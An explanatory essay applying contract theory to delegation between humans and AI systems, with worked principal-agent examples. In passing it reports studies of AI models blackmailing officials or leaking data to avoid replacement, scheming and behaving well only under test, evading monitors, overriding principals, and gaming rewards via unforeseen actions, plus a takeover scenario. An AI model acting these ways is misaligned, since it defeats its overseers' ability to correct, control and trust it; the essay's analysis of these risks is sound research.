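# How contract theory models delegation between one or many humans and one or many AI systems

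## The four delegation cells and the parts of a contract model

Contract theory is the branch of economics that deals with delegation between parties who want different things. One party, the principal, wants something done, and another, the agent, does it but would often rather do it differently or with less trouble. Economists ask what the principal should promise to pay, and for what, so that the agent does best for itself by doing what the principal wants. The textbook principals are employers, shareholders and insurers. More recently, researchers have modeled a human or a company as the principal and an AI system as the agent. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives the example of a brand that has an AI system produce its marketing campaign. AI companies mostly charge by subscription or by the amount of text processed.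 The brand could instead tie the payment to profit or audience engagement, which would give whoever receives the payment a reason to care about the result.

That example has one principal and one agent. Much delegation to AI involves several principals, several agents, or both, and economists have built separate models for these arrangements.

### Four cells

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) surveys research that might lower the risk of human extinction from AI. It sorts delegation by the number of humans and the number of AI systems, with humans listed first, so "single/multi" means one human and several AI systems. The definitions here come from that paper, but the examples are everyday ones.

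- Single/single delegation runs from one human to one AI system. A customer has an AI system phone the broadband company and argue about a bill.
- Single/multi delegation runs from one human to several AI systems. A programmer sets five coding agents to work on different parts of the same program.
- Multi/single delegation runs from several humans to one AI system. The members of a project team share one assistant, and they disagree about what it should do first.
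- Multi/multi delegation runs from several humans to several AI systems. Buyers and sellers in an online market each send an AI system to bargain for them.

The "single human" may be an institution, as long as it is united enough for an AI system to treat it as one person. Critch and Krueger consider it an open question when an institution meets that condition.

Most technical safety research at the time concerned the single/single cell. Critch and Krueger argue that delegation to a powerful AI system is unlikely to stay in that cell, and they describe four pathways out of it. Two of them add humans. Outsiders who see how much the system can do will want to own it or share control of it. The creators may also disagree about how to use it, especially if they never expected to succeed and so never settled the matter, and then they no longer act as one stakeholder. The other two add AI systems.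 The creators can make money by selling copies, and rival research groups have strong reasons to reproduce what they have seen. Critch and Krueger conclude that soon after one human can delegate effectively to one powerful AI system, incentives will probably exist for more people to share control of it, for someone to replicate it, or for both. They call this the multiplicity thesis.

This argument is about incentives, and some parts are stronger than others. The pathways that add systems are hard to dispute, since copying and imitation are normal in the software business. The pathways that add humans are less certain, because an outsider can want a share of control and fail to get it. Copying alone does not create a new kind of problem. If a thousand people each use their own copy of a translation program, there are a thousand separate single/single delegations. The situation changes once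 one person's AI system affects someone else.

Critch and Krueger warn that developers who have studied only one human with one system will not have allowed for the interactions that follow a wide release. Their example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, a sudden stock market collapse that they trace to the trading algorithms of competing owners. They also set out the optimistic view that people will manage to coordinate without new technical tools, as they did when they agreed to ban ozone-destroying chemicals 14 years after discovering the damage. They do not choose between the two forecasts, and recommend preparing for the multi/multi cell either way. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that real deployments increasingly have one AI system answering to several users with conflicting interests, which fits the direction Critch and Krueger predicted, at least for shared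 systems.

### The parts of a contract model

Critch and Krueger explain the single/single cell by comparing it to a chief executive, Alice, who delegates to an employee, Bob. Alice has to understand what Bob can do, explain to him what she wants, and be able to stop him if he goes wrong. The comparison leaves out Bob's pay, which an economist would consider first.

Suppose Bob sells machines for Alice. He can idle, which costs him nothing, work normally, which costs him 1 in effort, or work hard, which costs him 2. The month ends with no sale, a small sale worth 1 to Alice, or a large sale worth 7. If Bob idles, there is no sale. If he works normally, a small and a large sale are equally likely. If he works hard, the chance of a large sale is five in six, and otherwise the sale is small. On average, normal work brings Alice 4 and hard work brings her 6. The numbers come from the running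 example in Dütting and colleagues, but the sales job is added here.

Alice is the principal and Bob the agent. She sees the size of the sale but not Bob's effort. If the sale is small, she suspects that he worked only normally, but he might have had bad luck. Economists call this problem moral hazard, or hidden action. In a related problem, called adverse selection or hidden information, the agent knows something relevant before the contract begins that the principal does not. For example, Bob may know that the customers in his district have no money. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies both ideas to a supervising AI system that gives subtasks to specialised ones and cannot see everything they know or do.

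A contract is a rule, fixed in advance, that makes what the agent receives depend on something observable. Here it can only be a list of three payments, one for each kind of sale. Bob's effort costs him *c*, brings in sales worth *R* on average, and earns him an average payment of *T*. Bob's payoff is therefore *T* − *c*, and Alice's is *R* − *T*.

| Contract | Bob's payoff if he idles | if he works normally | if he works hard | What Bob does | Alice's payoff |
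|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 whatever happens | 2 | 1 | 0 | idles | −2 |
| 1 for a small sale, 3 for a large one | 0 | 1 | 2/3 | works normally | 2 |
| 3 for a large sale only | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | works hard | 3.5 |

Under the flat salary, Bob idles because effort is a burden to him and doesn't change his pay. Under the second contract, he does normal work. Under the third, he is indifferent between normal and hard work. Economists conventionally assume that an indifferent agent chooses what the principal prefers, because a slightly larger payment would lead him to do so anyway. No contract is better for Alice than the third.

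A contract is incentive compatible if the agent does best for itself by doing what the contract intends. In the table, the third contract is incentive compatible for hard work, but the second is not. A contract satisfies the participation condition if the agent does at least as well by accepting it as by refusing it. Bob gets 0 if he refuses, and he never does worse by accepting, because idling takes no effort and Alice cannot fine him.

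Rent is what the agent gains beyond the minimum it needs to take part. Bob's rent under the third contract is 1/2. If Alice could watch him work, she would pay him 2 for hard work and his rent would be zero. She gives up the extra 1/2 because she cannot watch him or fine him.

An outcome is efficient if it maximises the summed payoffs of all principals and agents. Payments cancel out of this sum because Bob gains what Alice loses. This leaves *R* − *c*, which is 0 for idling, 3 for normal work and 4 for hard work, so hard work is efficient. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own choice. It is an equilibrium for Alice to offer the third contract and Bob to work hard. This equilibrium is also efficient, but equilibria are not efficient by definition.

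With one principal, finding an equilibrium means finding her best contract, given how the agent will respond. If Bob also sold machines for Alice's competitor, each principal's best contract would depend on the other's. Economists therefore need further models when there is more than one principal.

### The economists' grid

Much of the older theory leaves out the case where several principals each write their own contract. Martimort (2013), in *Multi-Contracting Mechanism Design*, describes that theory as starting from one grand contract for the whole economy, and considers this framework useful for simple organisations and markets in isolation.

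*Games Played Through Agents* (Prat and Rustichini, 2003) studies delegation with several principals and several agents. Its 2001 draft placed this case on a grid much like the one that appeared in ARCHES two decades later. The original framework has one principal and one agent. Economists had already extended it to many principals and one agent, in Bernheim and Whinston's "common agency" model, and to one principal and many agents, in Segal's *Contracting with Externalities* (1999). Prat and Rustichini's model fills the fourth cell. *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Zuo, 2026), which studies contracts that stay good when the principal knows little about the odds, also starts from one principal and one agent and extends the analysis in both directions, though its model of one principal and many agents differs from Segal's.

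| Humans and AI systems | Model in Prat and Rustichini | Model in Zuo |
|---|---|---|
| One and one | original principal-agent model | bilateral principal-agent model |
| One and several | contracting with externalities | team production |
| Several and one | common agency | common agency |
| Several and several | games played through agents | none |

The left-hand column is an interpretation. Prat and Rustichini had in mind lobbies and politicians, or firms competing to hire workers. Treating humans as the principals and AI systems as the agents is a further step that needs its own defence. The fourth row also does more than combine the others. In Prat and Rustichini's setting, where each agent cares only about its own action and its own money, an efficient equilibrium always exists if there is a single principal or a single agent, but may not exist if there are several of each.

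### Why a count does not select a model

The second row of the table shows that the number of principals and agents does not determine the model. Its two models have the same numbers of each, but Prat and Rustichini let the principal pay each agent for that agent's own action, while in team production the principal sees only a joint result. In the version that Dütting and colleagues present, a project succeeds or fails as a whole and each agent receives a share of the proceeds, so each is tempted to let the others do the work. The programmer with five coding agents is in the first situation if she can check each agent's part separately, and in the second if she can only tell whether the finished program runs.

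So one has to know what each party observes, including what the agents observe about one another's contracts. Segal keeps one principal and many agents throughout, and finds that the source of inefficiency depends on whether the principal's offers are public or private. With public offers, inefficiency arises because the deals that other agents accept affect what an agent gets if it refuses its own. With private offers, it arises instead from the effects that agents have on one another at the efficient outcome.

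Choosing a model also requires knowing who contracts with whom. *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (2026) describes a chain in which a wealth manager is the client's agent and the AI system's principal. With two humans and one AI system, this case counts as multi/single, and the matching model would be common agency. Common agency doesn't fit the chain, because its principals are at the same level and compete for the agent, while the client and the manager do not compete for the AI system.

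An AI system that telephones a company about a bill talks to one human on behalf of another. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) points out that the person at the other end may pressure or flatter the system into giving away what its principal never authorised, and that existing tests of AI agents tend to treat the principal and the person spoken to as a single user. Only one of the two humans is a principal, so the delegation is still single/single. An AI agent's interests can also differ from Bob's. Bob has a cost of effort and maximises his own payoff. In *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management*, by contrast, the wealth manager's AI system is asked to maximise the objective it was given, and the hard part is getting what the humans know into the system.

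These questions matter most in the multi/multi cell, because that cell contains two quite different arrangements.

In one of the four cells, each human has their own AI system. *MPAC* (2026), a proposed protocol for coordinating AI agents that belong to different people, defines this case as two or more independent principals who each have at least one agent and have no authority over the others' agents. If agents of different principals disagree, no one has the authority to decide between them. Each human writes a contract only for their own AI system but is also affected by what the others' systems do. Economists call models of this kind competing hierarchies.

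In the other arrangement, all the humans share the AI systems. Prat and Rustichini stress that their game has "no natural relation" between particular principals and particular agents. Every principal may offer payments to every agent, and an agent may collect from several principals for the same action. The published abstract uses the term "multiple common agents". Dütting and colleagues describe a human case in which brands each engage several social media influencers, who each promote several brands. The structure would be the same if the companies all used the same handful of AI services instead of influencers. The models for this arrangement are games played through agents and, more generally, competing mechanisms.

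In the first arrangement, a human can influence a rival's AI system only through what their own system does, whereas in the second they can pay the rival's system. A result proved for one arrangement therefore may not hold for the other, even though both have several humans and several AI systems.

### Five tests of a model

A model with the right number of parties can still be a poor guide to delegation to AI. An adequate model passes five tests. Economists have not agreed on these tests as a standard. The tests are strict, so we may still learn something from a model that fails one.

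1. The model has the right parties and the right links between them. Common agency fails this test for the client, the wealth manager and the AI system, however sound its mathematics.
2. Its assumptions hold for AI systems. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) isolates one that is easy to overlook: a contract is an incentive only if the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses what to do, can act on the contract. Bob reads his contract and adjusts. A system that behaves the same under every contract has no incentives in the relevant sense. Dütting and colleagues add that familiar assumptions about rationality and about keeping commitments may shift when AI systems take part.
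3. An equilibrium exists. Without one the model gives no answer to the question of what the parties will do. Existence can depend on what counts as a choice: Prat and Rustichini's game always has an equilibrium if the parties may randomise, but not always one in which each of them settles on a definite action.
4. The predictions are definite. If a model has many equilibria, some efficient and some wasteful, almost anything that happens will agree with it. This can occur even in small cases, and Prat and Rustichini give one with two principals and a single agent.
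5. Someone has tested the predictions. The best evidence comes from AI systems working under contracts that differ in a known way. Evidence from human employees counts for less, and how much less depends on how far an AI system resembles Bob.

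## Whether an AI system can be treated as an agent under contract

Bob, the salesman of the running example, reads his contract, works out what each level of effort would bring him and picks the best. The models for all four cells assume an agent who behaves this way. If AI systems differ from Bob in the respects that matter, the mathematics of those models is still correct, but it doesn't describe AI systems.

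The argument for applying contract theory to an AI system has five premises:

1. The AI system has interests that can differ from its principal's.
2. It responds to what the principal offers.
3. The principal can commit to the contract and enforce it.
4. The principal knows which actions are possible.
5. The agent is not far more capable than the principal.

If all five premises hold, the principal can look for a contract under which the AI system does best for itself by doing what she wants. Economists seldom state these premises because few people would dispute them for a human salesman, so this list is a reconstruction. The premise about interests creates the problem, because an agent that wanted exactly what Alice wants would need no bonus. The other four make the problem solvable, and they can be partly true.

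### Three readings of "contract"

Whether the premises hold depends on what "contract" means. Writers on AI use the word in at least three ways and often switch between them.

On the legal reading, the contract is an agreement with the AI system itself, like the one between Alice and Bob. American law does not currently recognise an AI system as a party to such an agreement. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the standard summary of American agency law, only a person can be a principal or an agent. Kolt (2026) notes in *Governing AI Agents* that "person" there includes companies and governments, but only entities that can hold rights and incur obligations. A principal could still privately promise an AI system something, such as more computing time after good work, and use software to keep the promise. No court would enforce that promise, but it belongs under this reading because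 the system itself has to care about it. The legal reading needs all five premises to be true of the AI system itself.

On the training reading, the contract is the reward or objective that developers set when they train the system. Their software scores the system's outputs and adjusts the system to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The scoring rule meets the definition of a contract because the developers fix it in advance and it depends on something observable. But reward in training changes the system itself, whereas a bonus changes only Bob's circumstances. The system doesn't have to know about the contract or want anything beforehand, because the training procedure adjusts its behaviour in response to the score. Enforcement is automatic while training lasts. If the system ends up with interests that differ from the developers', those interests are a product of the contract. This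 reading depends most on the developers knowing which actions are possible, since a score can reward behaviour nobody anticipated.

On the company reading, the contract is a payment to the company that runs the AI system. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, assume that an AI agent maximises the user's payment minus the cost of carrying out the task, and they acknowledge that this partly conflates AI agents with their providers. The premises about interests, response and enforcement then have to be true only of the company, and they are easier to satisfy because a company has interests, reads its contracts and can be taken to court. However, the customer cares about what the AI system does, and the company can deliver that only as far as it controls the system. The company in turn delegates to the system, and the training reading applies to that second delegation.

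*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, a position paper by Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, concedes that "contract" is ill-defined for AI systems. It suggests that the contract begins when a developer releases the system to the public. Concealment of the system's aims before release is then adverse selection, and concealment of its actions afterwards is moral hazard. But the proposal doesn't specify what the system receives or on what condition, and without those there is no incentive.

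### Interests that can differ

The premise about interests is easy to justify for companies. A subscriber pays the same however much computing power an answer uses, so the company gains by using less. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen give the recent example of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which got worse at complex engineering tasks. Its creator, Boris Cherny, attributed this to two design changes, letting the model set its own thinking time and making medium the default effort level. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen treat the episode as preliminary evidence that AI agents behave as if they were maximising money, but it seems better evidence about the company, since the company chose the settings.

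It is harder to say whether AI systems have interests of their own. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Lemley and Casey, who write that robots don't necessarily care about money and will maximise whatever they are programmed to maximise. Kolt adds that the problem with AI agents is often a lack of competence, whereas contracts address a lack of motivation. For example, a customer service AI may misstate company policy because it hasn't encountered the situation before, and offering it a bonus would not prevent that mistake.

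The position paper by Rauba and colleagues relies on experiments with a different kind of failure, one that a lack of competence doesn't explain. In simulated settings, researchers at Anthropic gave models a goal that conflicted with their operators' plans, or let them discover that the operators were about to replace them. Models from every developer tested sometimes blackmailed officials or leaked information to competitors when nothing else would let them avoid replacement or reach their goals. Because the researchers built the conflict into the scenarios, the results show that such conflicts are possible but provide little evidence of how common they are in ordinary work.

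*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* uses this evidence to describe scheming in the terms of contract theory. It defines scheming as deliberately withholding or distorting information to advance an objective that differs from the principal's. Scheming is moral hazard when the system misbehaves now and hides it, and adverse selection when the system behaves well until people trust it and then exploits that trust. AI safety researchers call these "covert subversion" and "deferred subversion", but the paper considers both terms unnecessary.

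Treating AI deception as adverse selection justifies using the economic remedy only if the remedy's other assumptions also hold. Insurers deal with adverse selection by offering several policies, so that careful and careless customers reveal which they are by the policy they choose. This works because customers want cheap insurance. The position paper leaves for future research the question of how a deceptive AI system's choices would differ from an honest one's, and why.

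### Whether the system responds to an offer

The position paper also answers the objection that real agents are not the rational maximisers of economic theory. It argues that because developers train language models to optimise an objective, the assumption may suit the models better than it suits humans. This argument is too quick, because a training procedure can maximise a score and still produce a system that maximises nothing in particular when it runs. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen are more cautious. They say that AI agents' responsiveness to incentives is less clear than human workers' and depends on training, but they still think there is enough evidence that AI systems understand and react to economic incentives to make the maximising agent a useful model.

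*Incentive-Responsive Agents*, published in November 2026, proposes to measure the response. It sets three conditions for a real incentive. The principal must be able to set it and the agent to observe it before acting; it must depend on a verified outcome, because an agent that earns a bonus on its own word will always claim success; and it must change what the agent can do or what it gets. The paper then defines the elasticity of a "lever", meaning anything the principal can adjust:

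elasticity = (percentage change in return) ÷ (percentage change in the lever)

The return is the value of the successfully completed tasks divided by their cost. An arrangement counts as incentive-responsive if at least one lever has a nonzero elasticity.

This definition is too broad for contract theory because the levers include not only bonuses but also the model's size, thinking time, memory and authority to use tools. If Alice gives Bob a faster car, he will probably sell more machines even if he doesn't care about his pay, and by this definition he would be incentive-responsive. A lever that only wastes money also counts, because the elasticity can be positive or negative.

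The paper's simulation shows that when a larger bonus doesn't raise the return, the agent may be indifferent to pay or may already get enough. Raising the simulated agent's bonus by half increased the return by 1.7 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, even though the agent was programmed to respond to bonuses. The paper attributes this to the agent already working hard enough that extra pay made no difference. Cutting the agent's authority from an average level of 3.6 to 1, however, reduced the return by about 75 percent, since the agent could no longer carry out many of the tasks.

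The paper also reports an experiment with real language models. A small DeepSeek model received 60 tasks, such as finding a common slot in several calendars. In one condition, the prompt included a message that the model's bonus and continued employment depended on success. The model solved 54 tasks without this message and 52 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.62). In another condition, the more valuable tasks went to a stronger model with more thinking time, and any failed task could be tried a second time. All 60 tasks were then solved, but the cost was 4.8 times as high and the return fell from 6.64 to 1.62.

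The paper concludes that motivational messages do nothing, while allocating a task to a stronger model with a second attempt works. The improvement from allocation isn't evidence that models respond to incentives, since a stronger model with a second attempt would be expected to do better regardless of its goals. The finding about messages is also narrow. Nearly all the failures were in the 15 calendar tasks, so there was little room for an effect to appear. Nobody gave the model a reward either, so the message wasn't an incentive by the paper's own conditions. The experiment is a useful warning against motivational prompts, but it leaves open how a language model would respond if someone kept the promise.

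A better test would hold the model, thinking time and number of attempts constant and vary only the reward for success. Experiments that assign models private payoffs in a game come closer to this. It is hard to find a reward that a language model can receive; the author admits that "we cannot pay a language model". The simulation replaces wages with bonus credits for future computation, but these reward only a system that has its own uses for computing time.

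Developers might build an AI system that responds to contracts because it cares about its own resources. Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver's objection that such a system would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for someone else. Developers would then have created the problem that contracts are meant to solve. Alice cannot avoid this problem with Bob, who already has interests of his own, but it may be wiser not to give an AI system such interests.

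### Commitment and enforcement

Most contract models assume that a court will enforce whatever the parties sign. Kolt examines the ways of enforcing an agreement with a human agent and finds each doubtful for AI. Fines, prison and loss of reputation deter people who value money, freedom and what others think of them, but an AI system may not value these things. The principal can still end the relationship, but this can be expensive if the system is doing important work, and a capable system may resist. An AI system without legal rights also can't sue a principal who fails to deliver the promised reward.

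Two parties who expect to deal with each other again can sometimes do without a court. In the version that *Incentive-Responsive Agents* presents, the principal pays a bonus for every verified success and stops paying bonuses for good after a verified failure. Let *H* be the agent's payoff per period if it works hard, *L* its payoff if it takes things easy, and δ the weight it gives to the next period relative to the current one. If *L* is larger than *H*, the agent is tempted to take things easy. According to the paper, it will work hard anyway if

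δ ≥ (*L* − *H*) ÷ *L*

Suppose the bonus is 3. Hard work costs the agent 1.5 and succeeds five times in six, while easy work costs nothing and succeeds half the time. Then *H* is 1, *L* is 1.5, and the formula gives a minimum δ of 1/3.

The formula, however, assumes that the principal always catches easy work and that hard work never fails. In fact, the principal can't see effort, only failures, and hard work ends in failure one time in six. If every failure ends the bonuses, always working hard is worth *V* = 1 ÷ (1 − 5δ/6), while one easy period followed by hard work is worth 1.5 + δ*V*/2. Hard work is the better choice only if δ, the weight the agent puts on the future, is at least 2/3, twice what the paper's formula implies.

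The paper suggests raising δ by letting the system keep its memory, identity and record of past performance. It acknowledges that if continued operation is valuable to the system, the system may learn to protect itself from termination. This method of enforcement would then make the system harder to switch off.

Even a perfect court can enforce only what someone can observe. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* gives several reasons why observation is difficult. Nobody can yet read a system's aims from its internal calculations, and the reasoning a model writes out may not be what produced its answer. A human supervisor may need longer to check the work than to do it. A supervising AI system can spend longer checking, but can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Kolt expects people to use AI systems to monitor other AI systems, and warns that the monitors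 will have the same faults. These difficulties affect the company reading too, because a customer can tie payment to quality only if she can tell good work from bad.

Under the training reading, enforcement is perfect in one respect, because the system is adjusted according to its score without needing anyone's consent, but this enforcement ends when training ends. A system that can tell a test from real use may behave well only in the test, and the position paper cites evidence that models try to work out whether they are being tested.

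Market pressure can solve this problem only if people who can't enforce their contracts with AI systems notice in time to stop using them. A system that behaves well until people trust it shows no sign of a problem before then.

### Actions that nobody foresaw

Alice knew that Bob could idle, work normally or work hard. Suppose that Bob can also get a friend to order machines and return them the following month, and that Alice hasn't thought of this. Doing so costs Bob 0.5 and always looks like a large sale, but it is worth nothing to Alice. Under her best contract, which pays 3 for a large sale, Bob now gets 2.5 instead of 0.5, and Alice loses 3 instead of gaining 3.5.

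The outcome follows immediately from the assumption, which may be why economists have written few models of this kind. In the great majority of their models, the principal has a complete list of what the agent can do. Such models can't show that harmful surprises are unlikely, because the complete list rules surprises out.

An AI system that searches more widely than its principal can imagine will find more of these options. Kolt quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who observes that when a designer leaves something out of the objective, the system often finds a solution that pushes the missing thing to an extreme value. Kolt also imagines a user who asks an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months, a task that the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman proposed. The instruction doesn't specify which platform to use or which transactions are acceptable.

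Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't determine what the parties should do in every circumstance. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield applied this idea to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019). Kolt draws on their paper to argue that capable AI agents are likely to reach measurable goals at the expense of goals that are hard to measure. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen cite it to support the claims that it is difficult to communicate one's goals fully and that AI agents have no inherent common sense, values or standards to guide them when an instruction is ambiguous.

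Contracts between humans are incomplete too. Bob's contract doesn't mention sham orders, but he knows they are cheating, and a judge would too. A training reward is also an incomplete contract, but it has no shared understanding or judge to fill in what it omits. This difference has probably narrowed since 2019, because a language model trained on human writing can usually explain what is wrong with a sham order. However, the model may still place one if its training rewarded large sales.

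### Agents more capable than their principals

The premise about capability was central to a dispute over how economics applies to the dangers of AI. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had described a future in which AI systems become very good at pursuing whatever people can measure. Companies would increase their profits by manipulating customers and regulators, influence-seeking systems would spread, and humans would gradually lose control. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) that this fear doesn't fit the large literature on agency.

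Hanson understands the scenario as a claim that AI agents would keep such large rents, and serve their principals so badly, that humans would be far worse off than before. He finds it more plausible that losses grow in proportion to gains: if agents do twice as much for us, we lose about twice as much to their disloyalty and are still better off. Economists usually assume agents who reason perfectly, but still typically find modest rents. Hanson gives the example of a twelve-year-old monarch who needs agents to run the kingdom, and doubts that the child would do worse with more capable ones. He thinks anyone who claims that AI is radically different should have to argue for it.

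This argument treats perfect reasoning as if it were great capability. The agent in a contract model reasons perfectly, but only about a short list of options that the principal also knows. However intelligent Bob is, he can choose only among three levels of effort. Dangerous capability would mean finding the sham order, which the models don't allow for. The models also rarely make the principal less rational than the agent, because economists who study limited rationality have mostly focused on companies that write contracts for less sophisticated customers or employees.

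Small changes in the assumptions can also change the best contract and the size of the rent. Economists have few general theorems about contracts under moral hazard, and they get precise predictions by assuming more about the particular case. We can therefore infer little about rents for AI systems from modest rents for salesmen or fund managers.

Christiano's scenario also doesn't require unusually large rents. If Bob saves an ordinary salary and uses it to drive Alice out of business, his rent doesn't include her loss. AI systems could similarly collect normal rents for years and later use the accumulated wealth against human interests. A contract model describes how much the agent gets, but not what the agent does with it. It may also be unclear who gets the rent, since a company that owns an AI system can take most of what the system earns.

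The example of the monarch can also be used to argue the opposite. Edward V became king of England at twelve, and within three months his protector deposed him and took the throne as Richard III. Economists mostly study agents who would face a court if they tried something similar. But advisers have also overthrown adult rulers, so a few such cases don't show that the gap in ability was the cause. To judge that, we would need to know whether child monarchs lost their thrones more often than adults did.

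Hanson considers objections of this kind generic, since no literature has explored every combination of assumptions and one could dismiss any theory by pointing to a missing combination. He is right that it is easy to complain about unrealistic assumptions, but the complaint about unforeseen actions is more specific because it concerns the point in dispute. If economists have hardly modelled agents who can do things their principals never thought of, the lack of disasters in their models is not evidence that such agents are either safe or dangerous. Whether an AI system has a catastrophic option that its principal has overlooked is a question about AI, and contract theory can only work out what follows from the answer.

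Hanson's essay usefully notes that delegation is harder when agents' information and actions are hidden, outcomes are noisy, agents are unique, or agents can easily coordinate. Copying makes AI systems less unique than human experts, and competition between near-identical agents should keep their rents low. However, copies of the same model may also find it easier to coordinate against their principals.

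In a comment beneath the essay, S. Phelps agreed that the question needs evidence and pointed to a 2023 experiment by Phelps and Ranson, in which agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principal's objectives in a simple online shopping task. GPT-3.5 adjusted its behaviour more to differences in who knew what, while GPT-4 stuck more rigidly to the values from its training. Both models are long out of date, but if the pattern is general, training that gives a system firm values may also make it less responsive to contracts.

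### Which premises hold today

| Premise | Agreement with the AI system | Reward in training | Payment to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interests can differ | yes, in some experiments | yes, if the reward is imperfect | yes |
| The agent responds to the offer | no good evidence yet | yes, through the training procedure | yes |
| The principal can commit and enforce | only by private means | only during training | yes, where she can check the result |
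| The principal knows the possible actions | no | no | partly |
| The agent is not far more capable | depends on the task | depends on the task | mostly, for large customers |

These verdicts are judgements based on the evidence above. The entries for the company are not all positive, because a customer who knows the company may switch to a cheaper model still doesn't know everything the AI system might do. The verdicts in the first two columns of the last row are likely to get worse as AI systems overtake their users at more tasks.

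For now, contract theory has the most support when it treats the company as the agent. Treating training as the contract helps us think about what a reward leaves out, but in that case the contract creates the agent. Treating the AI system itself as a party to the agreement is closest to the case of Alice and Bob, but has the least support.

Treating the company as the agent can also change which cell applies. A programmer who uses five coding agents from one company has five AI systems but only one agent to pay, so a model of several separately paid agents may not fit. Kolt mentions a buyer and a seller whose AI systems bargain with each other although the same company developed and operates both. If the AI systems are the agents, each human has their own, as in competing hierarchies. If the company is the agent, the buyer and the seller share it, so common agency is the model to start from.

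## One human and one AI: the single principal-agent model

A customer asks a company to have its AI system repair a fault in her software. A repair is worth 100 to her. The chance of success is 0.8 if the company runs its best model and 0.4 if it runs a cheap one, and the best model costs 10 more to run. The customer can see whether the fault is gone but not which model worked on it, so she faces a moral hazard problem in which running the best model counts as effort. The company, rather than the AI system, is the agent here because the assumptions about interests and enforcement are easier to defend for a company.

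### The smallest bonus that works

Under a flat fee, the company runs the cheap model and saves 10. The customer therefore offers a bonus *b* for a successful repair and nothing for a failure. With effort the company expects 0.8*b* − 10, and without effort 0.4*b*. It makes the effort if

0.8*b* − 10 ≥ 0.4*b*

so the smallest bonus that works is 25. The expected payment is then 0.8 × 25 = 20, and after the cost of 10 the company has a rent of 10. The customer keeps 80 − 20 = 60. If she could see which model ran, she would pay 10 for the best one and keep 70.

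The rent equals what the company could have earned without effort, 0.4 × 25. The cheap model sometimes succeeds, and the company receives the bonus then too. A fine for failure would remove the rent, but in this example pay cannot be negative. In general, if effort costs *c* and raises the chance of success from *q* to *p*, the smallest bonus is *c*/(*p* − *q*) and the rent is *qc*/(*p* − *q*). Both grow as the two chances get closer, because success is then weaker evidence of effort.

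| Chance of success with the cheap model | Smallest bonus | Company's rent | Customer keeps, with the bonus | Customer keeps, paying nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 16.7 | 3.3 | 66.7 | 20 |
| 0.4 | 25 | 10 | 60 | 40 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 30 | 40 | 60 |

In the last row, the customer prefers to pay no bonus and accept the cheap model. Effort would still be efficient, since it produces 80 − 10 = 70 in total instead of 60, but she would have to give up too much rent to get it. So as cheap models catch up with the best ones, guaranteeing the best becomes more expensive, and at some point customers stop paying the bonus.

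The same formula corrects an example in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, in which an employer pays a gold miner a bonus of 100 for a good find. Hard work costs the miner 10 and raises the chance of a good find from one third to two thirds. If the miner doesn't mind risk, a bonus of 30 is enough to motivate hard work, and the smaller bonus raises the employer's expected profit from about 1,433 to 1,480.

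Noise is one of several influences on rent. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* also lists the agent's private information, the nature of the task and the degree of competition. The essay treats rents as the source of an AI system's possible wealth. Competition cannot remove the rent in this example. A rival company might offer to do the repair for a bonus of 20, but once hired it would expect to earn 6 from running the best model and 8 from running the cheap one. It would therefore run the cheap one, so the customer should turn the offer down.

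Rivals could compete the rent away by paying in advance. Suppose a company pays the customer 70 for the right to do the repair and collects the full 100 if it succeeds. Its expected profit is 80 − 10 − 70 = 0 if it makes the effort, and it expects to lose 30 if it doesn't. So it makes the effort, and the customer keeps the whole 70. This arrangement, which economists call selling the firm, requires a company that has 70 to spend and doesn't mind a one-in-five chance of losing it along with the cost of the work.

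### Noise and the fear of risk

A second standard model deals with agents who do mind. Effort *e* now varies continuously and costs the agent *ce*²/2. Output is *e* plus random noise with an average of zero and a variance of σ², and each unit is worth 1 to the principal. She pays a fixed amount *s*, which may be negative, plus a share *b* of the output. The agent dislikes risk, so it values an uncertain payment at its average minus *r*/2 times its variance, where *r* measures how strong the dislike is. (This holds exactly if the noise follows a bell curve and the agent's utility has a particular exponential form.) The variance of the pay is *b*²σ², so the agent's payoff is

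*s* + *be* − *ce*²/2 − *rb*²σ²/2

The agent raises its effort until one more unit costs as much as it earns, which gives *e* = *b*/*c*. The principal adjusts *s* until the agent is only just willing to take part, so she receives the whole surplus and wants it to be as large as possible. With *e* = *b*/*c*, the surplus is

*b*/*c* − *b*²/(2*c*) − *rb*²σ²/2

It is largest where its slope is zero, that is, where 1/*c* − *b*/*c* − *rb*σ² = 0. The best bonus rate is therefore

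*b* = 1/(1 + *rc*σ²)

If the agent is risk-neutral or there is no noise, the rate is 1 and the principal in effect sells the firm to the agent. If risk aversion *r*, the effort cost parameter *c* and the noise variance σ² all equal 1, the rate is 1/2. The agent then supplies half the efficient effort, and the surplus is 1/4, compared with 1/2 if the principal could observe effort. A higher *c* lowers the rate because a given bonus produces less extra effort.

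A large AI company's *r* should be close to zero, because it serves many customers, so its good and bad luck average out, and its shareholders can spread their money over other investments. A start-up that depends on one big customer would have a higher *r*. The formula therefore implies that large AI companies should carry nearly all the risk and take most of their pay as a share of the results. They mostly charge by subscription or by the amount of text instead, so something other than *r* must explain their prices, most likely the difficulty of measuring results.

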